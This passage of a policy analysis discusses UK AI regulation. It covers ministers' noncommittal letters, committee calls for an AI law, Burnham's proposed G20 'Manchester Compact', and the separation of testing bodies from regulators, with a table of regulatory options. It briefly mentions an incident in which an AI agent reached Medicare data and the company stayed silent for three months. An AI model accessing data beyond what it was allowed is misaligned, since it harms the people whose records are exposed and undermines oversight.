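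Narayan (2026) gave the government's position in a letter on 23 September to Byrne, whose committee had asked its own questions about regulation. The letter said ministers were "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration" and examining how existing institutions and rules needed to respond. It committed the government to nothing and left open whether voluntary commitments are enough. A fortnight later, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

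Parliamentary committees have been more definite. The human rights committee called existing law "patchy and confused" and asked for a dedicated AI law. It also wanted an oversight body with enforcement powers and rules for the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). In its response on 20 November, the government emphasised the role of existing specialist regulators. Byrne's committee doubts that any single measure will be enough and asks ministers for a strategy for how existing and new laws would fit together.

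Burnham wants an international agreement first. On 30 November he told senior MPs that he would use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. It would have four principles:

- people can control AI systems and step in when they go wrong;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
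- AI serves the public good, and developers keep it from people who would misuse it.

In the transcript *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister suggested that the independent experts might work inside the companies. He also said that some people at the companies had told him government needed to intervene.

The case for seeking an international agreement first is that a common standard would cover more developers than a British law could, and would spare companies from conflicting national rules. But Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham is aiming for agreement at a summit in November 2027, and that the government has no timetable for a domestic AI bill. He acknowledged that governments might have to start putting safeguards in place sooner. The day before he spoke, the UK institute had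 warned him that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though it was highly uncertain about this.

American opposition is the bigger obstacle. The G20 normally works by consensus, and the White House has urged G20 members to take a "hands off" approach to new global rules. According to *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026), Trump rejects the kind of rules Burnham is seeking. The United States did not sign the Paris Call, and a text it could sign might be no stronger than that.

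Even with a strong compact, governments would still need domestic laws. The G20 cannot fine a developer that hides an incident, so each government would have to turn the principle into a duty with a deadline and a regulator. Britain could draft that duty now and adjust it if the negotiations produce something better. A draft would also strengthen Britain's position abroad, because ministers could show other governments exactly what they meant by "quick to report incidents". For now, the Prime Minister's Office says only that Burnham has "asked" companies to be transparent and responsible. The government's planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours, but it is aimed at essential services, data centres and IT providers. Burnham acknowledged that the bill does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI.

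In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue that the institute should depend less on early access, with or without a law, because it lost access for 17 days and can no longer take it for granted. They want the institute to help build a British industry of independent AI testers, partly through Inspect, its free testing software, which other countries' institutes already use. The UK's accreditation service could certify firms that met the institute's requirements. They also want more research on unsolved problems, such as how to trace what AI agents have done.

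This would give the institute useful work that no foreign government could stop. It would not solve the access problem, because a certified British firm, like the institute, would need Anthropic's permission to test an unreleased Mythos model. The new work should therefore supplement early testing rather than replace it.

### Testing and enforcement in separate bodies

Legal powers might give the UK institute the access it lacks, but the objection is that developers would stop trusting it. An engineer who now shows testers a half-understood fault might call a lawyer first if those testers could fine the company. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* proposes making the UK institute an independent, technical and "non-regulatory" body. The think tank still treats a narrow AI safety bill as an initial part of the action Britain needs.

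The two positions are compatible if one body tests models and another enforces the law. American aviation has worked this way since 1976. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, collects confidential reports of unsafe incidents from them. The Federal Aviation Administration can punish pilots, but it generally cannot use a report against the person who sent it, except for accidents and crimes. Pilots and other aviation staff have filed well over a million reports. AI developers may not respond as pilots do, because they are companies with trade secrets and large legal departments. But the example shows that a regulator can leave some information with another body and still enforce its rules.

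It is hard to decide which findings the institute should share with the regulator. Developers would treat the two as one organisation if the institute shared everything, but if it shared nothing, the regulator would have to repeat the tests or work without them. A reasonable rule would be for the institute to report a serious fault to the developer with a deadline, and refer the case to the regulator only if the developer missed the deadline or refused access. Developers would then know in advance what would trigger a referral. The institute already talks to Ofcom, the communications regulator, about how to use its powers, and a formal rule could also clarify that relationship.

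The body that tests models does not always need to be separate from the regulator. The US Food and Drug Administration both reviews medical devices that use AI and can order them off the market, and Rost rates its accountability as strong. It does not need manufacturers' goodwill, because they must submit evidence before selling a device. The worry about trust is therefore most serious while access is voluntary. Once a law compels access, a regulator loses less by testing models itself, though it would still miss information that engineers might have volunteered to a separate testing body.

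### Choosing a course

A formal inquiry is easy to overlook because it falls between asking and passing a new law. Canada's Inquiries Act already lets the federal cabinet appoint a commissioner who can summon witnesses and demand documents, and the UK has a similar statute. Inquiries are slow and expensive, and a witness in California may refuse to come. But they suit a single serious event whose facts are in dispute, and they can begin before Parliament decides how to regulate chatbots.

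| Course | Facts that favour it | Example | When to escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The need is urgent, the company can meet it cheaply, and officials are still learning what to ask for | A direct line to the police | The company misses the deadline or answers only in part |
| Published commitment | The company agrees in principle, the work will take months, and an outsider can check the result | Better detection of users who return after a ban | The company misses a date or refuses a verifier |
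| Formal inquiry | Serious harm has happened, the company holds the evidence, and witnesses may disagree | OpenAI's decision in June 2025 not to call the police | The inquiry finds a fault that other companies could share |
| Statute | The need is permanent, several companies must comply, one refusal could cause serious harm, and legislators can define the duty | Reporting dangerous incidents | The regulator's own penalties rise with each refusal |

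Governments can ask and legislate at the same time. After the Medicare breach, Australia could have asked OpenAI for an immediate account of what its agent had reached, to help deal with the data already at risk, while drafting a law for future incidents in case a company again says nothing for three months.

Some duties are more ready for legislation than others. California already sets deadlines for incident reports, so another legislature can copy the structure and widen the definitions. A duty to refer dangerous users to the police is harder to write, because nobody has published how many harmless people companies would refer at a given threshold. A government would do better to require companies to publish their referral figures first, then set the threshold after seeing them.
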